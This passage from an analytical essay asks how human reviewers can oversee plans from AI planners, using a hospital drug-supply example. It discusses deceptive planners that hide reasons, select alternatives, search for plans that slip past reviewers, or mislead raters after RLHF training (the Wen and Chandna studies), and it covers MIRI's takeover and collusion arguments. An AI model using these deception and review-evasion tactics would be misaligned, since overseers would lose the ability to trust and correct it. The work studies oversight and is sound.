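But people don't always understand why their own decisions work, as Dai argued. Christiano had accepted that overseers sometimes expect an action to go well only because similar actions have gone well before, and that nobody can avoid this kind of reasoning. Dai imagined someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks who tries several defences. One of them happens to make the detector miss attacks, so the person uses it more and more. Nobody intended to deceive anyone, but the result is the same as with the security agent.

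Dai's example suggests that the danger is a matter of degree, depending partly on how many options someone has tried. A machine could try millions of defences where a person might try a dozen. Christiano had conceded that the risk could arise even in approval-directed agents, whose overseers rate actions without waiting for the results.

Towards the end, Christiano said he had been making two separate arguments. The first was that an overseer who approves only what they can foresee will be safer but less competitive. The second was that the obvious remedy, rewarding good results, is unsafe because the agent can make bad results look good. Dai's rule accepts lower competitiveness to avoid that danger. It is a better policy than Christiano's replies suggest for a hospital that can afford to miss some savings, but it does not guarantee safety, because it still lets through a harmful plan with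 a clear and persuasive rationale.

### When conditions change

Armies have a practical reason to explain the purpose of an operation, because subordinates can then act without further orders when it doesn't go as planned. Under US Army doctrine, commanders state their intent, which is the purpose of the operation and the situation that should exist at the end of it. Suppose a unit has orders to capture a bridge and finds it destroyed. The unit can't work out what to do next from the order alone. It should look for another crossing if the purpose was to get an army across the river, but it has nothing left to do there if the purpose was to keep the enemy from crossing.

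A reviewer who knows what a step is for can judge changes to a plan in the same way. Suppose the hospitals' supplier offers a discount for delivering every two weeks instead of every week. If one delivery were missed, the 12-day reserve would run out two days before the next, so the reviewer refuses the discount or asks for a 19-day reserve, which keeps the original five-day margin.

So far the reviewer has needed only the offered rationale. But suppose the planner also chose weekly deliveries because this supplier's version of the drug expires after 28 days, and didn't mention this. Under the original plan, a dose waits at most 19 days, because the hospitals first use the 12 days' stock already there and then the seven days' supply it arrived with. Under the reviewer's revision it could wait 33 days, and some stock would expire. The offered rationale was true and the reviewer used it correctly,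 but the revision didn't account for the planner's other reason.

A reviewer can make good revisions without knowing the planner's reasons, as long as the rationale the planner offers includes everything the revision affects. The planner's reasons matter more if the planner will make the revisions itself. If the reviewer believes the planner chose a supplier for its low price, the reviewer will expect the planner to propose a change when a cheaper supplier appears. A deceptive planner will instead look for a new argument for keeping the old one.

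The comparison with an army is imperfect because subordinates usually have good reason to believe what their commander says about an operation's purpose. Reviewers have less reason to believe an AI planner, since experiments have found that AI systems often give reasons other than the ones they acted on. The comparison may also reverse the roles. If people approve the plan and the machine adapts it, the machine has to understand the intent, and the hospitals should tell it plainly that patients must never go four weeks without the drug.

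### If the reviewer already knows the consequences

The main objection to this view is that reasons stop mattering once the reviewer knows what will happen. If the reviewer knows that the supplier has a 20% chance of shutting down this year, learning that the planner chose it for a corrupt purpose doesn't make a shutdown any more likely.

Real reviewers have only estimates, and the planner's reasons are evidence about how good those estimates are. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that the planner is hiding serious trouble at the supplier. If it is, the risk of a shutdown is 20% a year, and otherwise it is 3%. The average is

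0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 3.3%

Now the reviewer learns that the planner chose this supplier for some purpose of its own. The contract and the delivery records are unchanged, but the reviewer raises the chance of hidden trouble to 50%. The average risk becomes 11.5%, and the expected time without the drug because of shutdowns rises from about 6 hospital-days a year to about 19.

The consequences of approval also include what the planner does next. The corrupt Chancellor is more likely than an honest one to later add an exemption to the sugar tax that helps her husband's company. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), calls this the predictive significance of an agent's intentions. He thinks intentions often have no direct bearing on whether an action is permissible, but accepts that they help us predict how someone will behave. If the hospitals carry out one fixed plan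 themselves, the planner's future behaviour is almost irrelevant to them. But if the planner will place orders for them every week for five years, they are approving a long series of decisions that nobody has made yet, and the planner's reasons are among the best evidence they could have about those decisions.

A planner's bad reasons should alarm a reviewer much more than good reasons should reassure one. The mistaken planner has good reasons, and its plan still exposes the hospitals to a four-week shortage. A reviewer who learned only that the planner was honest might even check the plan less carefully.

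## The view that the reviewer must know why the alternatives are worse

On this view, approving a plan means choosing it over the alternatives, and a reviewer can't choose well if she has seen only one plan. Even an honest planner can reject a better plan. Suppose the hospital reviewer understands every step of the single-supplier plan, knows the planner's reasons and correctly forecasts a 3% chance each year of four weeks without the drug. She still can't tell whether to approve it. She should probably sign if every other plan is riskier, but if another plan would almost remove the risk for 4% more money, she should probably ask for that one.

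A reviewer who sees only one plan still compares it with leaving things as they are. The hospitals now run out of the drug 40 times a year, and the plan is meant to cut that to 15. Even with shutdowns added, the plan looks much better than doing nothing, but so would many other plans.

Comparing plans would also limit what a deceptive planner could get away with. Such a planner can look through the plans that a reviewer would accept and pick the one that suits its own purpose, so it doesn't have to propose anything terrible. If another plan served the hospitals better, the comparison would reveal the loss even if nobody discovered the planner's motive.

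### What "why this plan?" usually means

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher of science Peter Lipton defended the view that people explain an event by giving its cause. But an event has many causes, and they don't all make good explanations. Lipton's *Making a Difference* describes a famine in India that a peasant blames on drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government's failure to store food. Both can be right, because they answer different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the failure to store food explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

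Lipton argues that the answer to "Why this rather than that?" has to give a cause that made the difference. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. His wish to be among friends doesn't explain this, since he had friends at both. An invitation from Monash explains it only if Oxford didn't invite him too.

The hospital plan's rationale fails this test. Its reason for the 12-day reserve is that deliveries are weekly, which explains why the planner chose 12 days rather than 30. But it doesn't explain why the planner chose one supplier rather than two, if two would also deliver every week.

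Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of research from philosophy and psychology, concludes that people who ask "why?" want a comparison with some alternative, even when they don't mention one. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers the first question but not the second, since being hot would also explain turning on the air conditioning. Miller notes that some philosophers disagree and think people may simply be curious about how something came about. That is probably true of curious people, but a reviewer has to decide whether to choose the plan over its alternatives.

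Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected 168 questions from 15 people who had watched plans unfold in three videos. They classed 89.9% of the questions as contrastive. In the most common kind, with 75 questions, people asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out, without naming a replacement. People seem to notice that a step looks odd before they can say what they would do instead.

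### Adding the reviewer's alternative and planning again

Fox and colleagues had proposed answering "Why didn't you do something else?" by inserting the user's action into the plan and continuing from there. Krarup and colleagues turned the idea into a general method with four stages:

1. The user asks a question, such as "Why don't we use two suppliers?"
2. The system turns the question into a constraint φ that the current plan breaks, such as "the plan uses two suppliers".
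3. It adds the constraint to the planning model Π. The result, Π × φ, allows only those plans that worked in the original model and also satisfy φ.
4. The planner solves the new problem, and the user compares the new plan with the old one.

The user can then add another constraint, go back to an earlier one or stop. Each constraint is written into the problem as one more requirement, so the same planner produces every plan.

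In their example, two robots called Tom and Jerry store pallets in a warehouse. Jerry delivers both pallets, and the plan takes 20.003 units of time. The user sees Tom pass the shelf holding the second pallet and asks why Tom doesn't load it. The system adds to the goal a marker that becomes true only when Tom loads that pallet. The new plan takes 23.502 units, so the user learns that the idea works but is slower.

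A planner can also satisfy the constraint without doing what the user had in mind. When the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the new plan has Tom set it up, then continues as before without using the shelf. Krarup and colleagues therefore devised a stricter version, in which the added action must contribute to the goal. The planner satisfied this version with a plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again, for a total of 29.003 units.

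The hospitals could run into the same problem. A planner told to use a second supplier and minimize cost might order only one box a year from that supplier. That plan would satisfy the constraint but give no protection, and the reviewer might conclude that second suppliers are a waste of money. She would do better to require that either supplier can take over all the orders at once.

How the planner fills in the rest of the plan also affects how good a user's alternative looks. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) describes a user who wants to deliver two packages with one truck and keep the other truck in reserve. The user asks for the first package to go on the other package's truck, but the planner swaps the packages and both trucks still leave. In a variant of the problem, one driver starts a long way off. When the planner keeps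 everything before the user's change and replans only what follows, that driver still makes the long, unnecessary walk, and the delivery takes 186 units of time. When the planner also replans the earlier part, the delivery takes 104 with the same suggestion.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the method to plans that combine separate actions with continuous change, which would suit a stock level that falls a little every hour. However, Krarup and colleagues require the user and the planner to share a vocabulary of actions and objects. The mistaken planner has no term for a shutdown, so the reviewer can't ask it for the best plan that survives one. She can only ask for a plan with two suppliers, which looks worse in its model. Krarup and colleagues expect some users to conclude that the planner's model is deficient and their own plan is better, and a pharmacist who knows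 about shutdowns could well do so.

### Correcting the reviewer's picture of the problem

A plan can look wrong because the reviewer has a fact wrong. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as the correction of such mistakes. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and let C\*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The planner's plan is the cheapest in its own model, Mₚ, but not in the human's model, Mₕ:

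C(π, Mₚ) = C\*(Mₚ), but C(π, Mₕ) > C\*(Mₕ)

An explanation is a set of corrections that turns Mₕ into a new model M′. It is complete if the plan is optimal in the new model, so that C(π, M′) = C\*(M′). To find the smallest complete explanation, the system breaks both models into single facts and lists the ones that differ. It then searches outwards from the human's model, changing one fact at a time. After each change, it finds an optimal plan in the corrected model and checks whether the planner's plan has the same cost. It stops at the first set of corrections that passes this check.

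One example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. A person who doesn't know this will think the tucking is a waste of time. One correction, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make the plan look best to them. In two of the test domains, where the person's model differed from the planner's in ten ways, the smallest complete explanation never contained more than three corrections.

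Such a short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. For example, tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. Someone who learns that the robot must crouch, but doesn't know that tucking the arm makes it do so, will expect a separate crouching step and think the plan is wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues also describe a longer kind of explanation that still works whatever other corrections the person receives.

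In the hospital example, suppose the pharmacist correctly believes that suppliers sometimes shut down for weeks, so the single-supplier plan doesn't look best to her. The planner's model mistakenly leaves out shutdowns, and every correction must agree with that model, so the explanation would be "Suppliers don't shut down." If she accepts it, she replaces a true belief with a false one, and the plan looks best to her because she now shares the planner's mistake. But if she reads it as an assumption on which the plan depends, that one sentence is enough for her to find the fault. The method is therefore much more useful to reviewers who check the corrections than to those who trust them. It doesn't help a reviewer who never thought of shutdowns, because her model then doesn't differ from the planner's on that point.

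Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the planner already knows what the human believes, and that the human could find the optimal plan as well as the planner could. They point out that a planner could deceive people if it were free to offer corrections it knows to be false. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) imagines a rescue after an earthquake in which several piles of rubble force a team to take a winding route. Explaining the route truthfully means reporting all the piles, but a single false statement, that a certain door is blocked, would explain it just as well. A system that looks for the shortest explanation would choose the lie unless something forbids it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds that even a true explanation can amount to a lie by omission if it is short only because it leaves the listener's false beliefs in place.

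### One supplier or two

The hospital reviewer can now compare the options numerically. With one supplier, the chance of losing all supply is 3% a year. With two, if shutdowns are independent, the chance that both close in the same year is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, or about 0.09%. The chance of losing all supply is even lower, because the two shutdowns might come months apart.

Counting 168 hospital-days for a loss of all supply and one for each ordinary stockout, the plans compare as follows:

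| | One supplier | Two suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | As proposed | 4% more |
| Ordinary stockouts a year | 15 | 18 |
| Yearly chance of losing all supply | 3% | At most 0.09% |
| Average hospital-days a year lost to shutdowns | 5.0 | At most 0.15 |
| Average hospital-days a year lost in total | 20.0 | About 18.2 |

The planner was right that using one supplier saves money and prevents three stockouts a year. But once shutdowns are counted, patients go without the drug for slightly longer on average with one supplier than with two. The averages also understate the case for two suppliers, because four weeks in a row without a drug can do far more harm than 28 separate days spread over several years. When the reviewer asked why the alternative was worse, the correct answer was probably only that it costs 4% more.

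This answer depends on two numbers that neither plan contains: how long an ordinary stockout lasts and how likely both suppliers are to fail together. If an ordinary stockout lasts longer than about 1.6 days, the single supplier has the lower average total, because the three stockouts it prevents outweigh the shutdowns. The suppliers may also not be independent. If both buy their active ingredient from one factory, and half of each supplier's 3% risk comes from that factory, the chance of losing both is about 1.5% a year. The average total for two suppliers then rises to about 20.6 hospital-days, which is worse than for one. The reviewer must understand the consequences of both plans to compare them, so this view demands more forecasting than the view that she need only foresee what the chosen plan will do.

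### What patients must hear

British courts hold that a person must know the alternatives before agreeing to a risk. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in Lanarkshire in 1999. Babies of diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10% chance of getting their shoulders stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her this, because serious harm to the baby was rare and she thought most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities.

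In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. The obstetrician believed that caesareans were often not in women's interests, so her motives were very different from a deceptive planner's. But she withheld the fact most likely to change the decision, and a planner that leaves out shutdowns withholds the same kind of fact from the hospitals.

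In McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board (2023), the court settled who decides which alternatives are reasonable. A cardiologist had not offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a man who later died, because she didn't think they were appropriate for him. The court held that this was a matter for her professional judgement, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supported it. It gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor reasonably considers only four suitable. The doctor must discuss those four and may leave out the other six.

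The patient chooses from a list of treatments that the doctor has drawn up. This is tolerable in medicine because independent doctors can testify that a treatment should have been on the list. An AI planner that cuts ten thousand plans down to four might have no comparable peers. Even without any deception, other copies of the same model could support its judgement and be wrong for the same reason.

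### What US agencies must compare

The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires a US federal agency planning a major project with significant environmental effects to publish a statement that covers the alternatives. Regulations issued in 1978 called the comparison of alternatives the heart of the statement. They also required agencies to explain briefly why they had dropped other options from detailed study, and that explanation is close to what the hospital reviewer needs. The Act requires an agency to examine the options before it decides, but not to pick the one that is best for the environment.

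The duty is weaker than it was. In 2023 Congress defined it as covering a reasonable range of alternatives that are feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal, along with the option of doing nothing. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations, leaving agencies to follow their own procedures. The same year, in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how broad and detailed a statement should be. The Act still requires agencies to consider alternatives, but a court is now less likely to find that an agency considered too few.

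An agency can also shorten the list by how it states its purpose. In Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey (1991), the Federal Aviation Administration had examined only two options in detail, expanding Toledo's airport for a cargo company and doing nothing. A federal appeals court accepted this because the agency's aim was to help launch a cargo hub in Toledo, and building one elsewhere wouldn't achieve that. Similarly, if someone writes the hospitals' goal as "reduce stockouts through a single contract", using two suppliers is no longer an alternative.

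### Too many alternatives to compare

No reviewer can learn why every alternative is worse, because there are too many. The hospitals could use one supplier or five, hold any number of days' stock, and change either at any time. Even small problems have many trade-offs. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows users which goals they would have to give up to achieve another. A parent who asks how to find time to cook dinner might learn that it means missing the children's match. In the paper's larger test problem, 19 goals for one family's afternoon produced 224 conflicts.

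Software can help by narrowing the alternatives, but it then influences which ones the reviewer compares with the plan. Borgo and colleagues acknowledge that users might think of infinitely many alternatives, so their system lists the actions possible at the chosen point in the plan. Fouilhé and colleagues found in a pilot study that ordinary users struggled to think of questions, so they had a language model suggest some. In the main study, 61.7% of the 1,679 questions users asked were ones the system had suggested. The suggestions may have been good, but if a deceptive planner wrote them, it would be choosing most of the questions it had to answer.

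A planner that chooses which alternatives to show can make its own plan look best without saying anything false. It might show the hospital reviewer three rejected plans: one with five suppliers at a much higher cost, one with a single supplier and only five days' stock, and one that changes nothing. The reviewer could fully understand why each is worse without ever learning about the plan with two suppliers.

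Explanation systems commonly choose the closest alternative that would have changed the machine's decision. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) instead uses a separate model to predict what the person would have decided, and explains the machine's choice by comparing it with that prediction. This is a better comparison for a pharmacist who would have used two suppliers. It helps a reviewer less if they have no alternative in mind, or if their own idea is also poor.

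Reviewers don't need to compare a plan with every alternative, though. A shopper can choose a good car without knowing about every car on sale. For the hospitals, it might be enough to compare the proposal with the cheapest plan, the plan that does best in a bad year, and whatever the pharmacist would have done. But someone other than the planner should decide what counts as a bad year.

### Four billion proposals and 32 bits

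Picking from a menu of plans gives a reviewer little control over what is in them, and lengthening the menu hardly helps. A commenter on Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* supposed, as an upper limit, that people could read four billion proposals and pick the best. Choosing one of N equally likely items conveys log₂ N bits, so this choice would convey about 32 bits. A proposal for an advanced task would contain at least kilobytes, and a single kilobyte is about 8,000 bits. The commenter suggested asking for feedback instead. If people saw the four billion proposals in pairs and said which of each pair was better, they would convey up to two billion bits.

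The calculation is right, but it counts bits without regard to their importance. The choice between one supplier and two conveys only one bit, but it decides whether the hospitals risk four weeks without the drug. A reviewer who wants a veto over dangerous plans may need very few bits, as long as a safe plan is on the list. The argument is much more damaging if the planner's score has already removed the safe plans, because the reviewer can then choose only among unsafe ones.

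A reviewer can convey information more efficiently by stating constraints than by choosing among plans. Suppose she requires that no single company's closure may interrupt supply, and only one in a million possible plans meets this condition. Stating the requirement conveys about 20 bits, as much as picking one plan from a list of a million, and she doesn't have to read the list. The requirement also applies to plans that nobody has generated yet. This is a good reason to prefer a procedure like Krarup's, in which the reviewer can state a condition and demand a new plan, to one in which she can only pick from a list.

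### Getting alternatives from someone else

The hospitals can keep the planner from controlling the comparison by getting alternatives from other sources, as Drexler does with his several plan generators. The pharmacist could write down what she would do before she reads the proposal. A second planner could work on the same problem without seeing the proposal. A third could see it and try to beat it on a measure the hospitals choose, such as the longest time any patient might go without the drug. The third planner should be rewarded only if its plan really is better on that measure, so that it has no reason to offer a weak alternative that makes the original look good.

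A reviewer can also use an alternative from an imperfect source more easily than a forecast from one. A forecast is useful only if the reviewer has grounds to believe it, whereas the reviewer can evaluate an alternative independently of its source, even if that source is a careless planner or a rival supplier's sales team. The rival's salespeople, for example, would certainly have mentioned that a second supplier was available.

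Extra planners help only as far as they differ. If each of five planners independently has a 30% chance of proposing a plan that survives a shutdown, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But five planners with the same delivery records and the same score may all reject the second supplier, and their agreement would probably make the reviewer more confident than if she had asked only one.

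## The view that no human understanding is enough

A pharmacist could have written the hospital plan herself and can find its flaw as soon as someone mentions shutdowns. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, worries about projects that no person could plan. Two people at MIRI have given reasons to doubt that a reviewer's understanding could make such plans safe.

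### Plans that are dangerous whatever the motive

Rob Bensinger argues in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that the danger lies in the sequences of actions that reach very ambitious goals. He imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, knowing only that it would produce a fast computer simulation of a human brain. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

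One reason is that such a project needs knowledge and technology that could also do a lot of damage. Another is that a plan for almost any ambitious goal is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove possible threats. People need resources that the plan could use for something else, and they might get in its way, so the planner could have reason to harm them without hating them. A reviewer with a complete and honest list of the planner's reasons might find only the goal she had set.

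Bensinger says this is true of the vast majority of plans that reach such goals, but not all. He also concedes that a random draw is a poor approximation of machine learning. He argues that people trust everyday plans because the plans are weak or come from human brains, which have a great deal in common. Critics reply that language models learn from human writing, so their plans should resemble human ones. Bensinger answers that a system can predict people without being like them, just as you don't need to be a cloud to predict clouds. Imitation is probably a good guide to the familiar parts of a plan, but nobody has written a successful brain-simulation plan for a model to imitate.

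Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) reconstructs a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth about a machine that only writes plans. Someone asks it how to cure cancer, intending to inspect its plans and throw away the unfriendly ones. Raemon objects that the person may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and may have to read a great many before finding a good one. Wentworth thinks people imagine that if they asked for 100 plans, about half would be reasonable. In his view, most possible plans don't work, and most that do involve seeking power in ways that are bad for people.

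Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that one could make the same argument about winning a chess game, proving the Riemann hypothesis or taking over the galaxy. The argument is clearly wrong about chess, and he guessed that it was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis too, but he was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Anyone who applies it to cancer therefore has to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess. Alpöge's proof with Claude suggests that Ngo guessed right about the Riemann hypothesis. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Buying drugs for six hospitals isn't isolated, but it is easy, so Bensinger's argument is little reason for the hospitals to worry.

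### Outputs that people can't check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, addresses review more directly. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. By a pivotal output, he means one powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

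He argues that because people can't already do such a thing, the AI's plan must depend on something they don't know, even if that is only the fact that these actions lead to the result they want. Their own knowledge then won't be enough to work out what else the actions will do. The AI also considers options that people would never think of, and it acts in a world that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky says people could foresee every effect of an AI's plan only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. They couldn't foresee as much even with an equally intelligent human opponent who was trying to fool them.

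Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they have never heard of. They would have step-level understanding but no rationale. However, they could learn the physics from a patient teacher, as Schulman hoped reviewers would, or run the machine and feel the air. A trial works well for an air conditioner because a faulty machine does little harm, but it's a poor way to check a plan that people can carry out only once.

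Yudkowsky thinks people also understand the human mind poorly, and that a superintelligent planner could exploit it in ways they wouldn't recognise even if they saw the strategy. Reading the planner's explanation might then be dangerous in itself. Nobody has shown that an explanation can have this much power over a careful reader. But if it can, asking the planner to explain more would only expose the reviewer to more of its influence.

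Most reviewers don't need to foresee every effect of a plan. An engineer can certify a bridge without knowing how it will change house prices in the next town. But she can ignore house prices only because she knows which effects could make a bridge unsafe, and Yudkowsky doubts that people would know which effects could make a pivotal act unsafe.

Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that AI systems could reduce the danger in less dramatic ways, for instance by advancing safety research or convincingly demonstrating the risk. No single contribution would have to be decisive, and people might be able to check many of them separately. If he is right, human review could still be useful even if Yudkowsky's claim is true of decisive outputs.

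### Searching for a plan that passes

Even a planner no cleverer than the reviewer can get a bad plan past her if it tries enough plans.

Suppose a careful reviewer would approve only one harmful plan in 10,000. This would be excellent protection against a harmful plan that reached her by accident. But a planner that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that she would approve. If N is the number of harmful plans in the search and f is the fraction that would pass, the expected number is fN, and the chance that at least one would pass is

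1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

if each plan's chance is independent. With f at one in 10,000, this is already about 50% after 7,000 plans.

The hospitals could ask for a fuller explanation, with the planner's reasons, a forecast and a comparison with other plans. Suppose only one harmful plan in a million would then pass. A search through a million harmful plans would find about one that passes, but a search through 100 million would find about 100 again. The planner could also write a thousand explanations for the same plan, which would give it up to a thousand chances to find one the reviewer likes.

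More searching is useless only when f is exactly zero, as it would be for plans that break a reserve limit that the ordering system enforces.

How much the reviewer should worry about those 100 plans depends on the planner's goal. Suppose the search also turns up 1,000 harmless plans that work, and the reviewer would approve 900 of them. A deceptive planner whose goal requires harm will submit one of the 100 harmful plans. A planner that shares the hospitals' goals will try to submit a harmless one, so the reviewer's blind spots matter only when the planner makes a mistake. A planner that is indifferent to harm, and picks at random from the plans that would pass, will submit a harmful one 10% of the time.

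With the fuller explanation, only one harmful plan would pass alongside the 900 harmless ones, so the indifferent planner's rate would fall to about 0.1%. Searching longer would not change that rate if the search kept finding harmful and harmless plans in the same proportion. Better explanations can therefore give lasting protection against an indifferent planner, but a deceptive planner can make up for them by searching longer.

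Bensinger's argument is worrying, if it is right, because the proportion of harmful plans matters a great deal. If there were a million harmful plans for every harmless one, even the indifferent planner would submit a harmful plan about 99% of the time under the original standard, and would still do so more than half the time under the stricter one.

The deceptive planner also needs to know which plans will pass. If the planner had to guess, the reviewer would have a 99.99% chance of rejecting its first harmful plan, and the hospitals might then stop using the planner. Yudkowsky thinks training on human ratings would teach the planner this, because people's mistakes are regular enough to predict. A system that has learned to predict ratings perfectly has also learned when the raters make mistakes.

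### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's judgements, then train the language model to get high scores from it.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried this with two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing two simple tests, similar to the checks people had made in a pilot study. Thirty-five experienced readers reviewed the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10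 students with programming experience reviewed the programs, with ten minutes for each.

Training raised the reviewers' approval by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points but hardly changed how often the model was right. The reviewers also accepted many more of its wrong answers:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
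| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and kept its arguments consistent. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and faulty programs sometimes passed them all. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actually being correct, it misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

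Later work has cast doubt on the size of these effects. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original study's code and found that it drastically shortened the passages during training. In roughly 87% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right.

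Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but showed both models the full passage, used a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that it was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance, but the original problem still didn't return. They repeated only this one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. They don't dispute that training on approval creates a reason to mislead people, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

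The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes a model misleading. They are better evidence of what can happen when a model has no good way to earn approval by being right. Neither study used a judge that couldn't read the whole passage to train a model that could, although that would be closer to the situation of a reviewer who knows less than the planner.

### Is judging easier than inventing?

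Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong that people couldn't check a powerful AI's work. He writes that in virtually every field of research and development, checking an answer is "much, much easier" than producing one. Someone who could never design a computer chip can run programs on one and see how fast it is. Many mathematicians can follow proofs they could never have found.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that his view of AI differs from Christiano's mainly over how hard it is to check work. He thinks checking often takes nearly as much expertise as doing the work, because the hard part is knowing what to ask. The hospital plan supports both views, because its flaw is easy to miss until someone asks about shutdowns, and then easy to confirm.

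Flaws can survive expert scrutiny even when nobody is hiding them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. A planner trying to hide a flaw could choose one that experts were likely to miss, so success at checking honest work may be weak evidence that reviewers can check deceptive work.

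A critic can help by raising the question the reviewer missed. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a language model that looks for bugs in a program. If the model names a line and an input that makes the program fail, a person can confirm the bug much more easily than find it. In the hospital example, a critic would only have to point out that the delivery records contain no shutdowns. The reviewer wouldn't have to trust the critic, because she could check the records herself.

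If a critic caught 99 of the 100 harmful plans that would otherwise pass, only one would be left. But a deceptive planner could search for plans that get past both the critic and the reviewer, so critics also change f without making it zero. Yudkowsky adds that sufficiently intelligent AI systems might cooperate against the people who set them up as rivals. This is speculative, and a more immediate problem is that critics, like extra planners, can share the first planner's blind spots.

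Removing the planner's incentive to exploit the reviewer may work better. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit an evaluator if developers train the system on the evaluator's output, or if the system is aware of its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the system's goal is largely independent of that output. MONA removes some, but not all, of this incentive. The hospitals could go further and never use the reviewer's decisions in training. She would still have blind spots, but the planner would have no particular tendency to find them.

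The pressure can easily return by accident. If the hospitals try ten planners and keep the one whose plans the reviewer approves most often, they are selecting for approval even though none of the ten was trained on it. Sending a rejected plan back until the reviewer accepts it has a similar effect. A planner with a harmful purpose of its own would still have a reason to get its plans past the reviewer, whatever its developers had rewarded.

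### The particle accelerator

A reviewer who doubts her own judgement can refuse every plan she doesn't understand. Christiano illustrates the drawback with an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that no one can follow. The overseer can either approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

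Suppose the design would save $100 million but might have a hidden fault that would cost $2 billion to fix. Signing off is worthwhile on average if the chance of such a fault is below about 5%. The overseer can't estimate that chance from an argument they don't understand, though they might learn something from tests of the magnets or from the AI's earlier designs. An overseer could reasonably take the risk if the worst outcome were a wasted building, but would have a much better reason to refuse if it were an irreversible catastrophe.

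If Yudkowsky is right, the only safe choice is to refuse every plan he considers powerful enough to matter. If Christiano is right about checking, people would have to refuse far fewer plans. They could also reconsider a refusal once physicists had worked through the argument, so the loss might not be permanent.

The overseer can get some idea of how much performance would be lost by refusing the obscure design. To do this, the overseer can ask someone other than the planner for the best design that physicists can follow, then test both designs in a simulator that the AI didn't build. If the two perform almost equally well, refusing the obscure one loses very little.

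## Whether the reasons AI systems state are the ones they acted on

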